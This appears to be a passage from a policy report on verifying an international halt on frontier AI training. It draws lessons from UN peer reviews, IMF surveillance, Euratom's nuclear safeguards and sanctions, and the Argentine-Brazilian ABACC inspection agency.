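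Some reviews were much friendlier than the average. Of the 64 states that spoke at Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 congratulated it on its record. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy, and France avoided the subjects of torture and free expression. Because speaking time is limited, a state has good reason to ask its friends to fill that time with praise, often on the understanding that it will do the same for them.

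Terman and Voeten found no evidence that states review others more gently in the year of their own review, as they might if they were trading favours. This is only a weak test, because every state knows that its turn will come within a few years, and fear of retaliation could soften all reviews equally.

The study's other main result is more encouraging for a coalition of friends. A state is six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation when the critic's voting is one standard deviation closer to its own, and eight points more likely for the harshest recommendations. Terman and Voeten argue that a government can dismiss a rival's criticism as hostility, but criticism from a friend signals that the friendship may be at risk. The evidence is stronger for voting similarity and arms supplies than for alliances. An alliance raises acceptance by three points when the model leaves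 out voting, but by only one point, which is not statistically significant, when voting is included.

States do not always carry out the recommendations they accept. Terman and Voeten cite a count by the non-profit UPR Info, which found that within two and a half years states had at least partly implemented 48 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 per cent of those they had not. Acceptance probably did not cause the whole 29-point difference, because states tend to accept what they already plan to do. Even if it did, six more acceptances per 100 recommendations would lead to fewer than two more being at least partly implemented.

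Friends may also choose demands that are easier to accept. In an interview with UChicago News, Terman said that leaders usually criticise their friends only when they care strongly about the norm, and even then take steps to avoid a very bad reaction. Three levels of severity are too few to capture careful wording, so some of the apparent influence of friends could come from tact. Friends could also be less lenient than they appear, because the record includes only comments made aloud in the session, and a government that says little there may have complained to its friend in private.

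A newer study by Terman, *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, uses the same UN reviews and finds that political relationships matter more as accusations become more damaging to the accused state, with adversaries more likely to shame each other on sensitive issues. Few accusations between allies would be more sensitive than breaking a halt with a secret AI programme, so the small average effects probably understate how reluctant a coalition's members would be to accuse one another.

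### Leniency in professional institutions

Having professional staff do the review does not necessarily make it impartial. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) assesses its members' economies, usually every year or two, and publishes a notice summarising its executive board's views. In *IMF Surveillance and Financial Markets*, Fratzscher and Reynaud (2010) collected 157 of these notices on 36 emerging economies from 2001 to 2007. Both researchers read every notice and scored it from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very favourable).

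Countries with strong growth and low inflation received better assessments. But countries with political influence, such as a director on the IMF's board or a seat on the UN Security Council, did better than their economic figures warranted. When a notice came out, the extra interest that investors demanded on a country's bonds fell by up to half a percentage point more for influential countries than for others. On $10 billion of debt, half a percentage point would save $50 million a year.

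Fratzscher and Reynaud stress that the scores are subjective, and the results may not apply beyond these 36 countries. The market reaction is also hard to interpret. If investors knew that the IMF flattered influential members, they should have ignored the flattery. They may instead have taken a favorable notice as a sign that the IMF would lend the country money in a crisis.

How the IMF writes its assessments is a warning for a joint inspectorate. Staff study the economy, but the published assessment gives the view of the board, whose directors speak for member governments. Officials draft it before the board meets and revise it during the meeting to reflect the directors' opinions, particularly where they differ from the staff's. This is another reason to send inspectors' findings to all members at once.

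Fratzscher and Reynaud also found more favorable assessments for countries that owed the IMF more relative to the size of their economies, which fits earlier evidence that the IMF protects its own loans. An AI inspectorate would have no loans to protect, but it might worry that reporting a serious violation would end the coalition and the inspectorate with it.

Stricter procedures can help. The 44 states in the Working Group on Bribery of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) review one another's record of prosecuting companies that bribe foreign officials. The state under review cannot block the report, and the group can send a mission to its ministers or make it repeat a failed review. In a 2015 survey of delegates and staff, 76 per cent of respondents thought the group put a lot of pressure on states. Yet after two decades, 21 of the 44 had never concluded a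 foreign bribery case. Delegates who felt the pressure in Paris often had little power over the ministries and prosecutors at home.

### Judging a policy and counting chips

The Universal Periodic Review rarely uncovers previously unknown abuses. It therefore tests whether governments will criticise their friends (r in the deterrence condition) but provides almost no evidence on their ability to find hidden cheating (d).

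An inspector who counts chips or reads a power meter has less room to be lenient than a diplomat commenting on free speech, because the count has a right answer and another inspector can repeat it. Leniency is more likely to affect which rooms inspectors ask to see, how long they stay and which explanations they accept.

Small acts of leniency can add up. Suppose a member declares 10,000 H100 chips at a site and inspectors find 9,600. The operator says the other 400 broke and went back to the supplier. Inspectors from a friendly state might accept this, and the risk seems small, because 400 chips would need about a century to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. But if inspectors accept the same explanation at 50 sites, 20,000 chips are missing, and these could complete the run in two years if they worked together without much loss of efficiency. A coalition could guard against this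 by adding up the missing chips across all sites in each country.

AI inspectors would have to make some judgements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that chemical weapons inspectors can ask whether a banned substance such as sarin is present, while AI inspectors may have to ask whether a capability is dangerous. If a coalition banned dangerous capabilities, its inspectors would make the kind of judgement in which governments favour their friends. If it limited training compute instead, inspectors would mostly count things, although members would still have to judge when to lower the limit.

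## What Euratom's inspectors may do, and what they have done

Euratom's inspectors mostly check nuclear plant operators' records against the material in their stores, and they have done this in friendly countries for more than sixty years. On paper, they have stronger powers than almost any other international inspectorate. The European Commission, the executive body that employs them, has used those powers cautiously, and in one important case very slowly.

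### Why six states agreed to it

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom Treaty in March 1957, and it took effect at the start of 1958. Western Europe was short of energy, and the six wanted to build a nuclear industry quickly. The United States, the largest supplier of nuclear material, would export it only to buyers who used it for civilian purposes and could account for where it went. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2025) that the six wrote safeguards into the treaty mainly to meet this condition. They also saw safeguards as a way to stop West Germany from developing nuclear weapons.

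According to Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, some American officials wanted the IAEA to check nuclear exports to Western Europe. Others preferred Euratom's own inspectors because they thought a common inspectorate would strengthen Western Europe's unity and its ties with the United States. Those who favoured Euratom won. Alliance politics seems to have mattered more than any judgement about which inspectors would be stricter.

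So the six accepted inspection in return for something they needed from the United States, which could refuse to sell it. A halt coalition could try the same with chips. But the United States never joined Euratom and admitted no Euratom inspectors itself, and in a halt coalition nobody could easily make inspection a condition for the United States. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, could try, but it relies on the United States for its defence.

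### From declaration to sanction

Article 77 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from its "intended uses as declared by the users", and that members keep the promises Euratom has made to foreign suppliers. Euratom has co-operation agreements with nine countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia.

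Under Article 78, nuclear plant operators must describe their plant's basic technical characteristics to the Commission. The Commission must also approve the chemical techniques for processing spent fuel, which is when a plant can separate plutonium. An AI inspectorate with a similar power could reject a data-centre design that made monitoring impossible. Article 79 requires operators to keep records that account for all their material. Operators report directly to the Commission, and their government cannot withhold or change the reports. Under Article 80, the Commission can require operators to put surplus plutonium or enriched uranium in a store that it supervises.

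Article 81 gives inspectors access "at all times" to all the places, data and people they need. If someone refuses, the Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days whether to order the inspection. If three days is too long to wait, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. National authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. Several tonnes of uranium would be hard to hide in three days, but a data centre operator could stop a forbidden training run and wipe the records in an afternoon.

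Under Article 82, inspectors must report every infringement to the Commission, which may order the member state to end it by a set date. If the state does not comply, the Commission or any other member concerned can go straight to the Court, without the preliminary exchange of arguments that EU law normally requires.

Article 83 covers companies. The Commission may punish them in four ways, in order of severity:

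1. It can issue a warning.
2. It can withdraw special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance.
3. It can place the company under an outside administrator for up to four months.
4. It can take away some or all of the company's nuclear material.

Most of these articles involve one of the four concessions of sovereignty: letting inspectors in, revealing secrets, letting others judge compliance and accepting penalties.

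| Article | What the state concedes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | Judgement of compliance | Its operators declare the use against which the Commission checks them |
| 78 and 79 | Secrets | Its operators must notify it of what they tell the Commission |
| 80 | Custody of surplus material | Owners can have the material back on request |
| 81 | Entry | The Commission consults it once about each inspector, and it can send escorts, who may not cause delay |
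| 82 | Judgement of compliance | A court has the last word, not the Commission |
| 83 | Penalties | It helps choose the administrator, and a company's appeal normally suspends the sanction |
| 84 | Nothing | Material for defence stays outside |

This is a large transfer of power. As Mildenstein notes, safeguards are no longer a matter of national sovereignty for member states. But while inspectors *must* report what they find, the Commission *may* then go to court, punish a company or order a state to act. In terms of the deterrence condition, the treaty nearly guarantees that a finding reaches Brussels, but leaves the rest of r to the Commission's discretion.

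### Defence and undeclared material

Article 84 exempts from inspection material meant for defence while a plant is specially processing it for that purpose, and afterwards when it is in a military establishment. France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons since Britain left, therefore keeps its weapons programme outside Euratom's inspections, although the Commission inspects its civil plants. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, two years after the treaty took effect, and the treaty did not forbid it. Euratom's inspectors check whether operators use material as they have declared, not whether the use is peaceful.

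The Court of Justice has read the exemption broadly. Britain refused to give the Commission information about disposing of radioactive waste from Jason, a reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich. Agence Europe (2005) reported that the Court sided with Britain, ruling that the treaty does not apply to military installations. The dispute concerned waste rather than diversion of nuclear material, but the ruling leaves the Commission little say over any site a member runs for military purposes.

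An exemption this wide would probably ruin an AI halt. Armed forces are among the most likely users of a forbidden model, and a government could train it in a military data centre. Euratom can tolerate the exemption because the treaty never required France to give up nuclear weapons. A halt coalition might instead exempt a fixed number of chips for secret military work, such as 5,000 H100s, which are too few to finish a frontier training run in a useful amount of time. Inspectors would still need some way to confirm that secret military work used no more chips than the limit allowed.

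The second gap is undeclared material. Euratom's inspectors look for mistakes in an operator's accounts, differences between a plant and its description, and signs of diversion. According to Mildenstein, relying on a 1997 study, they do not routinely use methods that could expose undeclared work, such as testing the surroundings for traces of radioactivity. Since 2004, a separate agreement has given the IAEA wider powers to look for such work in these countries.

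### How the inspectors work

Much of the checking is done on computers. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections*, operators send their data electronically to a database that tests whether each report is punctual, complete and consistent. Another automated check, transit matching, compares what one plant has sent with what another has received. Inspectors then visit the plant to check whether it still matches its technical description, examine its records, and verify its stock and flow of material.

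*Safeguards in France* (Bonino and Oddou, 2019) reports that Euratom carried out 326 inspections in France in 2017, which took about 1,399 person-days. This was about 37 per cent of Euratom's inspection effort across the EU, so the total must have been around 3,800 person-days. The average French inspection took a little over four person-days, for instance two inspectors for two days.

Operators usually know when inspectors are coming. The Commission carried out 82 inspections without notice or with at most 48 hours' notice in 2020, and 62 in 2021. There were nearly 900 inspections in the EU in 2017, if France's share of them was similar to its share of the inspection effort. Short-notice visits may therefore make up a little under a tenth of inspections. This estimate is rough, partly because the pandemic may have reduced the numbers in 2020 and 2021, and the Commission stopped inspecting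 Britain after 2020.

The Commission has a good reason for announcing most visits, because the material at many plants, including power reactors, is technically difficult to divert. That reason does not apply to data centres, so a halt coalition could copy Euratom's ratio of announced to unannounced visits only if it also monitored the chips continuously.

Rules about records also go out of date. In 2022 the Commission found that its 2005 safeguards regulation had gradually become less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear industry had changed. Its replacement, Regulation 2025/974, took effect on 6 July 2025. According to the European Commission (2025), the new regulation requires more electronic reporting and eases the burden on users of small amounts of material. It also provides for "safeguards-by-design" at some complex installations, meaning that builders plan for inspection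 before construction. New templates cover plants that do not yet operate, such as underground repositories for nuclear waste.

The second regulation came twenty years after the first. It took effect about eighteen months after it was proposed, because the member states' governments had to approve it. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would grow about elevenfold in that time. A halt coalition would need a quicker way to change its technical rules, perhaps by letting the inspectorate update them unless a majority of members objected.

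### Nine sanctions since 1958

Mildenstein lists eight decisions in which the Commission punished nuclear operators, the last in 2006. The list omits a ninth, against a Portuguese research centre in 2021, so it could be missing others.

| Year | Operator | Country | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | ANF Lingen | Germany | Administration for four months |
| 1992 | UKAEA Dounreay | United Kingdom | Warning |
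| 1994 | Escuela Técnica Superior | Spain | Warning |
| 1994 | ATUE Cadarache | France | Warning (unpublished) |
| 1996 | Jenson Tungsten | United Kingdom | Warning |
| 1997 | Enusa Juzbado | Spain | Warning |
| 2005 | UKAEA Harwell | United Kingdom | Warning (unpublished) |
| 2006 | British Nuclear Group Sellafield | United Kingdom | Warning (repealed in 2009) |
| 2021 | National Nuclear Research Centre (CTN) | Portugal | Warning |

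The Portuguese centre was late in giving the Commission a correct description of its installation, and it could not produce a complete inventory of its nuclear material from its accounts. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021 pursuant to Article 83* (2021) gave the centre a warning and three months to report on how it had corrected these problems.

### The uranium that flew to Seattle

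The only company to receive more than a warning, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, had exported uranium by accident. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990 relating to a procedure* (1990) describes what happened at the company's fuel factory in Lingen, north-west Germany. On 8 May 1990, workers moved a pallet carrying four boxes of uranium in order to unpack one. Somebody then left the pallet outside, near the empty containers, and forgot that it still held three boxes, which together weighed about 147 kilograms.

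Three days later another employee was loading 72 empty containers for a sister plant at Richland, in Washington State. The employee saw that the forgotten containers had labels warning of radioactive material, assumed they were empty like the rest, and replaced the warnings with "empty" labels. The uranium went by lorry to Luxembourg airport and by cargo plane to Seattle. A routine radiation check at Richland found it on 15 May. The seals showed that nobody had opened the boxes. The Lingen factory told the Commission the next day.

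The Commission accepted that this was carelessness and not diversion. But it considered a warning too mild, because the factory had no back-up checks and someone could easily have enriched the uranium further, to a level of strategic value. It decided to place the company under administration for four months. The Commission and the German government were to choose the administrator together. The administrator would have access to every office and document and could give orders to managers, but only on safeguards. The company went to the Court of Justice, which in 1993 confirmed that the Commission can act against past infringements as well as continuing ones.

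The inspectors played no part in the discovery. Operators have to give the Commission eight working days' notice of an export, but they can't do so if they don't know that they are exporting. The annual stock check would presumably have shown that three boxes were missing, but it ended on 4 July, seven weeks after they reached Richland. That is probably soon enough for low-enriched uranium, but a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run in less time.

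### Sellafield's plutonium

The accounting problems at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, were more serious. The worst was in B30, an old concrete pond full of spent reactor fuel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the ponds there held an estimated 1.3 tonnes of plutonium, about 400 kilograms of it in sludge on the bottom. The water was too murky and the radiation too strong for inspectors to check the contents quickly and accurately.

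Mahony reported in *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield* that Euratom's inspectors first visited B30 in 1986 and inspected it every year from 1991. It was March 2004 before the Commission used Article 82 to order Britain to produce a plan. The Irish Times' *EU warns UK to clean up Sellafield or face fines* reported that Loyola de Palacio, the energy commissioner, said the problem had been known for a long time and called into question "the credibility of our safeguards". Britain replied with a draft that de Palacio dismissed as having no clear timetable, no detail and no money. In September 2004 the Commission decided to take Britain to court.

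Little seems to have happened next. In October 2005 an Irish minister told Ireland's parliament that the dispute was still going on and that he had written to the new energy commissioner about it (Oireachtas, 2005). Article 82 allows any member state concerned to go to the Court itself once a deadline has passed, but Ireland, one of Sellafield's fiercest critics, apparently preferred to leave that to the Commission.

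*EC forces BNFL to clean up dangerous waste*, a campaign briefing, accuses the Commission of failing to act for fourteen years while assuring the European Parliament that all was well at Sellafield. The Irish Times reported that the British government admitted nobody could count the fuel precisely but objected to the use of rules meant to keep nuclear material out of the wrong hands, and that the Commission accepted that the waste was secure. The objection was reasonable, because the conditions in the pond that hindered inspectors would also have hindered a thief. The right of access "at all times", even when backed by a court order, was also of limited use here because the water was too murky for inspectors to count the fuel precisely.

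The European Commission's warning of February 2006 concerned the accounts and reports at Sellafield as a whole. Crosbie reports in *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'* that the Commission's spokesman said it could not be sure what was happening to the nuclear material at any given time. Inspectors could not do their work properly, the accounts were not up to date and the operator had changed technical features of the site without telling the Commission. A year earlier, inspectors had found nearly 30 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for; the IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. The environmental news site edie reported that this discrepancy was not the direct reason for the warning. The Commission stressed in its *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006 pursuant to Article 83* (2006) that it had not found that any material was lost or diverted.

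The operator had four months to fix the faults and six more to prove that the remedies worked. In April, about ten weeks after the warning was issued, the operator appealed, which automatically suspended the warning. The two sides then put the court case on hold and negotiated. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 3 August 2009* (2010), they agreed on a list of improvements and met regularly to review progress. Commission officials checked the results on site and found that the operator had done what was necessary, and the Commission repealed the warning.

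### Compliance, leniency or small faults

Eight warnings in nine cases could mean that operators obey the rules, that the Commission is lenient or that the faults were small. The count alone is not enough to tell which, because nobody has published how many infringements the inspectors found and dealt with informally. There must have been many, since the list contains no sanction from the first 32 years, and it is hard to believe that every plant in Western Europe kept perfect books from 1958 to 1990.

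The published decisions give some support to the idea that the faults are small. Lingen, Sellafield and the Portuguese centre all broke rules on records and reports, but the Commission found no diversion at any of them. However, the penalties only loosely matched the danger. The Commission put the Lingen factory under an administrator after it briefly mislaid low-enriched uranium, which it admitted the next day, but only warned Sellafield, whose plutonium accounts the Commission could not trust.

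One explanation is that the Commission had few practical ways to punish Sellafield more severely. Withdrawing assistance hurts only a company that receives it. Appointing an administrator would have required the approval of the British government, which owned the operator. Taking away the plutonium was hardly realistic, since somebody else would have had to store it. A halt coalition could face the same difficulty with a laboratory whose government protects it, which is another reason to prefer penalties that do not need that government's help.

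Politics may have played a part too. When de Palacio challenged Britain in 2004, she was also trying to pass a package of nuclear laws that Britain and others were blocking. Mahony reported that the Commission wanted to make an example of Britain for the countries of central and eastern Europe. Political motives can make an inspectorate harsher or more lenient. The Commission also has a more lasting conflict of interest, because the Euratom Treaty gives it the job of helping the nuclear industry grow.

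Sellafield eventually improved through negotiation rather than punishment, as the managerial school would have predicted for a plant with old buildings and poor records. But this took three and a half years from the warning, and the B30 dispute had been running for much longer. Overall, the record looks like one of poor bookkeeping that the Commission patiently corrected. It provides little evidence about how the Commission would treat a member that cheated on purpose, because no sanction on the list involved such a member.

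### What clean accounts can prove

Kilb (2015), a Euratom official, makes a stronger claim in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, writing that the Commission's powers have ensured that "no major case of diversion has been detected" since 1958. The Plumbat affair of 1968, in which a cargo of uranium vanished at sea between two member states, seems to conflict with this claim. Even without that case, the value of the record as evidence would depend on how likely the inspectors were to detect a diversion. If, for illustration, three diversions had taken place, inspectors with a 90 per cent chance of catching each one would miss all three, and so leave a clean record, only once in a thousand times. With a 20 per cent chance, they would do so about half the time.

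For declared material, the chance of detecting a theft depends on how well operators can measure. An accountant takes the opening stock, adds what arrived, subtracts what left and compares the result with the closing stock. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". At Lingen it came to about 0.1 per cent of the total stock in 1990. Small percentages matter more at a plant that handles plutonium in bulk. If a plant processed 5,000 kilograms a year and could measure it only to within 1 per cent, it could not tell a theft of 30 kilograms from a measurement error. A gap in the accounts therefore doesn't prove theft, and someone who stole small amounts over time could go undetected even if the accounts balanced.

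Accounting for compute could be easier in this respect, provided that inspectors can trust the records of what each chip did. A site with 700,000 H100s has about 255 million chip-days a year. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 14.5 million of them, or nearly 6 per cent, so inspectors who could account for 99 per cent of the site's work would notice the gap. A stricter limit would be harder to enforce. A run one-tenth as large would take less than 0.6 per cent of the site's year, which those inspectors could miss, and a cheater could divide it among several sites.

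## How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, a large executive body backed by a court. Argentina and Brazil have managed with far less for more than thirty years. Their joint agency, ABACC, has about two dozen permanent staff and a list of part-time inspectors who cross the border to check the other country's plants. It is the closest working arrangement to peer inspection between friendly states, although relations between the two countries were not clearly friendly when they began to plan it.

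### From secret plants to shared inspectors

In the 1970s military governments ran both Argentina and Brazil. Both countries refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members, apart from five nuclear-armed states, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each suspected the other of wanting a bomb, and they were also arguing about dams on the Paraná river. Relations began to improve while the military still ruled. The two governments settled the dam dispute in 1979, and the next year Brazil's president, João Figueiredo, went to Buenos Aires and signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation.

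Argentina and Brazil's most worrying nuclear plants enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to about 4 per cent for most power reactors or about 90 per cent for a bomb, and much of the equipment is the same for both uses. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Brazil's navy was developing centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes, and President José Sarney announced its success in 1987. The IAEA had no safeguards on either programme. Each government told the other country's president before making its announcement.

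By then civilians governed both countries. Sarney and Argentina's Raúl Alfonsín signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy in November 1985 and set up a working group. Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's centrifuge site at Aramar, in São Paulo state, in April 1988. The presidents could not measure uranium on these tours or establish that the host was hiding nothing else, but each government had opened its most secret plant to the other before any treaty required it to, which made the next request harder to refuse.

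Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, announced a common system for accounting for nuclear material in November 1990. The two countries signed the agreement that created ABACC in July 1991, and its first inspections followed in 1992. In December 1991 they also signed a four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, which took effect on 4 March 1994, according to IAEA records. For less than two years, therefore, ABACC inspected some plants without the IAEA.

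Outside opinion mattered more to Argentina and Brazil over time. Costa finds, in a dissertation on their nuclear diplomacy, that they focused on building confidence in each other in the 1980s and on credibility and trade in the 1990s. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

### Friends, or rivals becoming friends

Argentina and Brazil had mostly moved from rivalry to friendship before inspections began. By the time ABACC sent inspectors to count uranium, the two countries had settled their dispute over the dams, signed a cooperation agreement and exchanged presidential visits. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) notes that their competition never grew into an arms race and that South American states have almost no reason to seek nuclear weapons.

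In September 1990 Collor went to an air force base at Cachimbo, in the Amazon region, and ceremonially closed a deep shaft that appeared to be meant for nuclear tests. The two countries signed the agreement only ten months later. Argentina and Brazil both had real suspicions for inspectors to test. Allies in a halt coalition might start without such suspicions, and so might have less interest in sending good inspectors.

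Still, by 1991 neither country expected a war with the other. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Argentina could make little military use of what an inspector saw at Aramar, so the usual obstacle to inspection between rivals had mostly gone. A coalition of friendly states would start from the same position, but its members would be much more tempted to cheat. Argentina and Brazil gave up weapons that neither seems to have wanted badly, whereas the leading members of an AI halt would be making a far deeper commitment. ABACC is therefore good evidence that friendly states can agree on inspection, but poor evidence that such inspection would stop a determined cheat.

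### Argentines in Brazil, Brazilians in Argentina

Argentina and Brazil share almost everything in the agency equally. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024*, a commission of four, two from each country, sets the guidelines and supervises the work. A secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians works under it, with eleven administrative and support staff. The two most senior officials swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year.

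Each country nominates inspectors, and the commission appoints them to inspect plants in the other country. The inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries, and the secretariat calls them up for particular missions rather than employing them full time.

ABACC argues that inspectors from the industry do the job better, which is plausible. Someone who runs a fuel factory knows how long a repair should take, which pipes should be warm and which of a plant manager's excuses are implausible. The agency also gets this knowledge without paying a hundred salaries, and the inspectors keep their skills current in their ordinary jobs. AI changes faster than nuclear engineering, so a full-time inspector who left a laboratory three years ago might struggle to recognise what its computers are doing.

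Like other peer inspectors, these inspectors may be tempted to exchange favours, because they return to employers whose own plants the other country will soon inspect. The two industries also do business together; INVAP, an Argentine state company, has helped to design a research reactor for Brazil. Nobody has shown that either has led inspectors to soften a report.

Inspectors and the people they inspect also get to know each other through training and ceremonies. In December 2025 six ABACC inspectors and six from the IAEA took a course on how to inspect Brazil's enrichment plants. ABACC reports that the navy's technology centre and the company that owns the Resende plant helped to run the course, part of which took place at Resende. In 2024 ABACC's two senior officials attended the launch of a Brazilian submarine at the navy's invitation. Inspectors learn a plant's layout faster from the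 people who run it, and refusing to attend ceremonies would achieve little. But an inspectorate this close to a navy would probably find it awkward to accuse that navy of anything.

Because the commission is evenly split, neither country can outvote the other, and a disagreement along national lines could leave it deadlocked. If one country seriously breaks the agreement, the other may suspend or end it and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States. Unlike the European Commission, ABACC cannot put a company under an administrator or take away its uranium.

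### The inspectors' workload

The agency's figures for 2024 show a lot of activity by rather few people.

| | In Argentina | In Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities at the end of the year | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Checks of the full stock | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| All inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
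| Inspector-days of work | 156 | 387 | 543 |
| Inspector-days of availability | 445 | 767 | 1,222 |

ABACC called up 28 of the 47 Argentines on its list and 27 of the 53 Brazilians. If they inspected only in each other's countries, the Argentines called up averaged 14 days of inspection each that year and the Brazilians about six. At 220 working days a year, 543 inspector-days is the work of two and a half full-time people. The higher figure for availability, which presumably includes travel and waiting, equals the work of five and a half.

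Brazil has a third of the facilities but received 71 per cent of the inspection effort. One reason is that inspectors had to be at the Angra 2 power station almost continuously between April and September, while it moved spent fuel into dry storage. Brazil also has three of the five enrichment facilities. Brazil seems to accept more visits than Argentina even though the two countries have equal rights. The United States would likewise have to accept more visits than other members of a halt coalition, because it would have most of the coalition's large data centres.

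Unannounced inspections made up 15 per cent of the total, and the agency carried out some of the others at short notice. At Euratom, unannounced and short-notice inspections together seem to make up a little under a tenth. A small agency with part-time staff can therefore carry out surprise inspections, although an inspector who has to ask an employer for leave and then cross a border has more chances to reveal the visit beforehand.

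The agency also uses equipment to monitor the plants. In 2024 the inspectors applied 1,265 seals, and the agency owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries' plants. Inspectors made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments and took 49 samples of nuclear material, plus 56 environmental samples that laboratories could test for uranium particles. The secretariat also processed 579 accounting reports from the two countries, and the agency carried out 95 audits at plants.

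The numbers for 2025 were similar. ABACC reports 119 inspections, 75 facilities, 98 inspectors and 45 cameras. It safeguarded 4,780 "significant quantities" of nuclear material, each roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb. Much of it is presumably plutonium in spent fuel, which nobody can use in a weapon without separating it first.

A halt coalition could not copy this workload, because large data centres would need continuous monitoring and ABACC averaged only about seven inspector-days per facility in 2024. Keeping two inspectors at a single data centre every day of the year would take 730 inspector-days, more than ABACC used for all 75 facilities. The transfer at Angra 2 accounted for much of the agency's effort even though it lasted only part of the year. A coalition monitoring computers would have to rely even more on cameras, seals and meters, with inspectors visiting mainly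 to check that nobody had tampered with them.

### The screened centrifuges at Resende

Brazil's best-known inspection dispute was with the IAEA, not Argentina. In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, in Rio de Janeiro state, with centrifuges developed by its navy. It put panels around the centrifuges and refused to let IAEA inspectors see behind them. Brazil said it was protecting an original and unusually efficient design. Some foreign analysts suspected that the panels hid parts copied from a European design, and others worried that Iran would demand the same treatment.

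Inspectors can learn a good deal about an enrichment plant without seeing a centrifuge, because uranium is neither created nor destroyed inside one. If they know how much natural uranium went in and how enriched the product and the waste are, they can calculate how much product there should be:

product = feed × (feed % − waste %) / (product % − waste %)

where the percentages are shares of uranium-235. From 100 kilograms of natural uranium, at 0.711 per cent, a plant that makes 4 per cent fuel and leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste should produce 11.1 kilograms of fuel. If it made 90 per cent uranium instead, it would produce less than half a kilogram. Inspectors who weigh and sample the containers could hardly confuse the two.

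The calculation fails if uranium can enter or leave through a pipe the inspectors don't know about. An operator could then feed in undeclared uranium, take out undeclared product and still present accounts that balanced. So the IAEA had a stronger case for seeing the pipes than for seeing the centrifuges.

Under the settlement the two sides reached in November 2004, Brazil kept the machines covered but gave inspectors a better view of the pipes, valves and connections around them. Neither side got everything it had asked for, and the plant opened in 2006. The US government had been relaxed about the dispute. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, said on a visit to Brazil that October that he was not concerned that the country wanted nuclear weapons. The United States was much less forgiving toward Iran at the time, with better reason, but Iranian officials must have noticed the contrast.

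Argentina does not seem to have pressed for a better view, and ABACC had reportedly accepted similar screens at the navy's smaller plants. They may have been lenient, ABACC may have thought its measurements were good enough, or Argentina may have seen the merit of screens because it had its own enrichment plant to protect. The demand for more access came from the outside inspectorate. A coalition that relied on peer inspectors alone might never have pressed for more access, and it would have learned less about the plant.

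Screens would be a bigger problem in a data centre, which has no equivalent of the uranium balance. Inspectors could tell from power use and cooling how hard the chips had worked, but not what they had computed.

### Looking for plants that nobody has declared

Most of ABACC's work concerns material that the two countries have declared. The IAEA's Additional Protocol also requires states that accept it to tell the agency more about their nuclear industry and to let inspectors look for secret work in some places where they have declared no nuclear material. Most states with significant nuclear activity have accepted it, including the members of Euratom.

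Argentina and Brazil have long refused to conclude an Additional Protocol, as Costa describes. According to the Carnegie Endowment, many South American governments hesitate to accept further obligations because the nuclear-armed states have done so little to disarm. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks governments' nuclear policies, has urged Argentina to conclude one and bring it into force.

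Brazil also argues that it is already inspected more than most countries. In a statement published by the United Nations (2015) for that year's review of the NPT, it said that all its nuclear material was "doubly verified", by ABACC and by the IAEA. This argument has had some success. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, tightened its rules on selling enrichment technology. It asked buyers to have an Additional Protocol, but accepted a regional system like ABACC as a temporary substitute.

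Checking the same material twice reduces the chance of missing a theft at a known plant, but it does little to uncover an unknown plant, because the second team of inspectors visits the same sites as the first. ABACC's environmental samples could contain uranium particles that reveal forbidden enrichment at a plant the inspectors visit, or possibly near it, but an operator could avoid detection by using a building they never enter.

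In 2024 the secretariat concluded that there was no evidence of non-compliance. In the same report, it also concluded that both countries had complied with all the terms of their agreement. The stronger conclusion is justified only if the inspectors would have found any violation. That is a reasonable assumption for Angra 2, but much less so for the rest of Brazil, a country of 8.5 million square kilometres.

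For a halt coalition, this gap would matter more than the screens at Resende did, because a cheat would have good reason to use undeclared data centres.

### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine, which raises the question of what inspectors may see inside a military programme. The four-party agreement allows Brazil to use nuclear material for propulsion, but only under "special procedures" that it must agree with the IAEA. The fuel will come from plants that ABACC and the IAEA already inspect. Inspection becomes difficult when that fuel goes into a reactor whose design the navy regards as secret, and later into a vessel that may be at sea for months.

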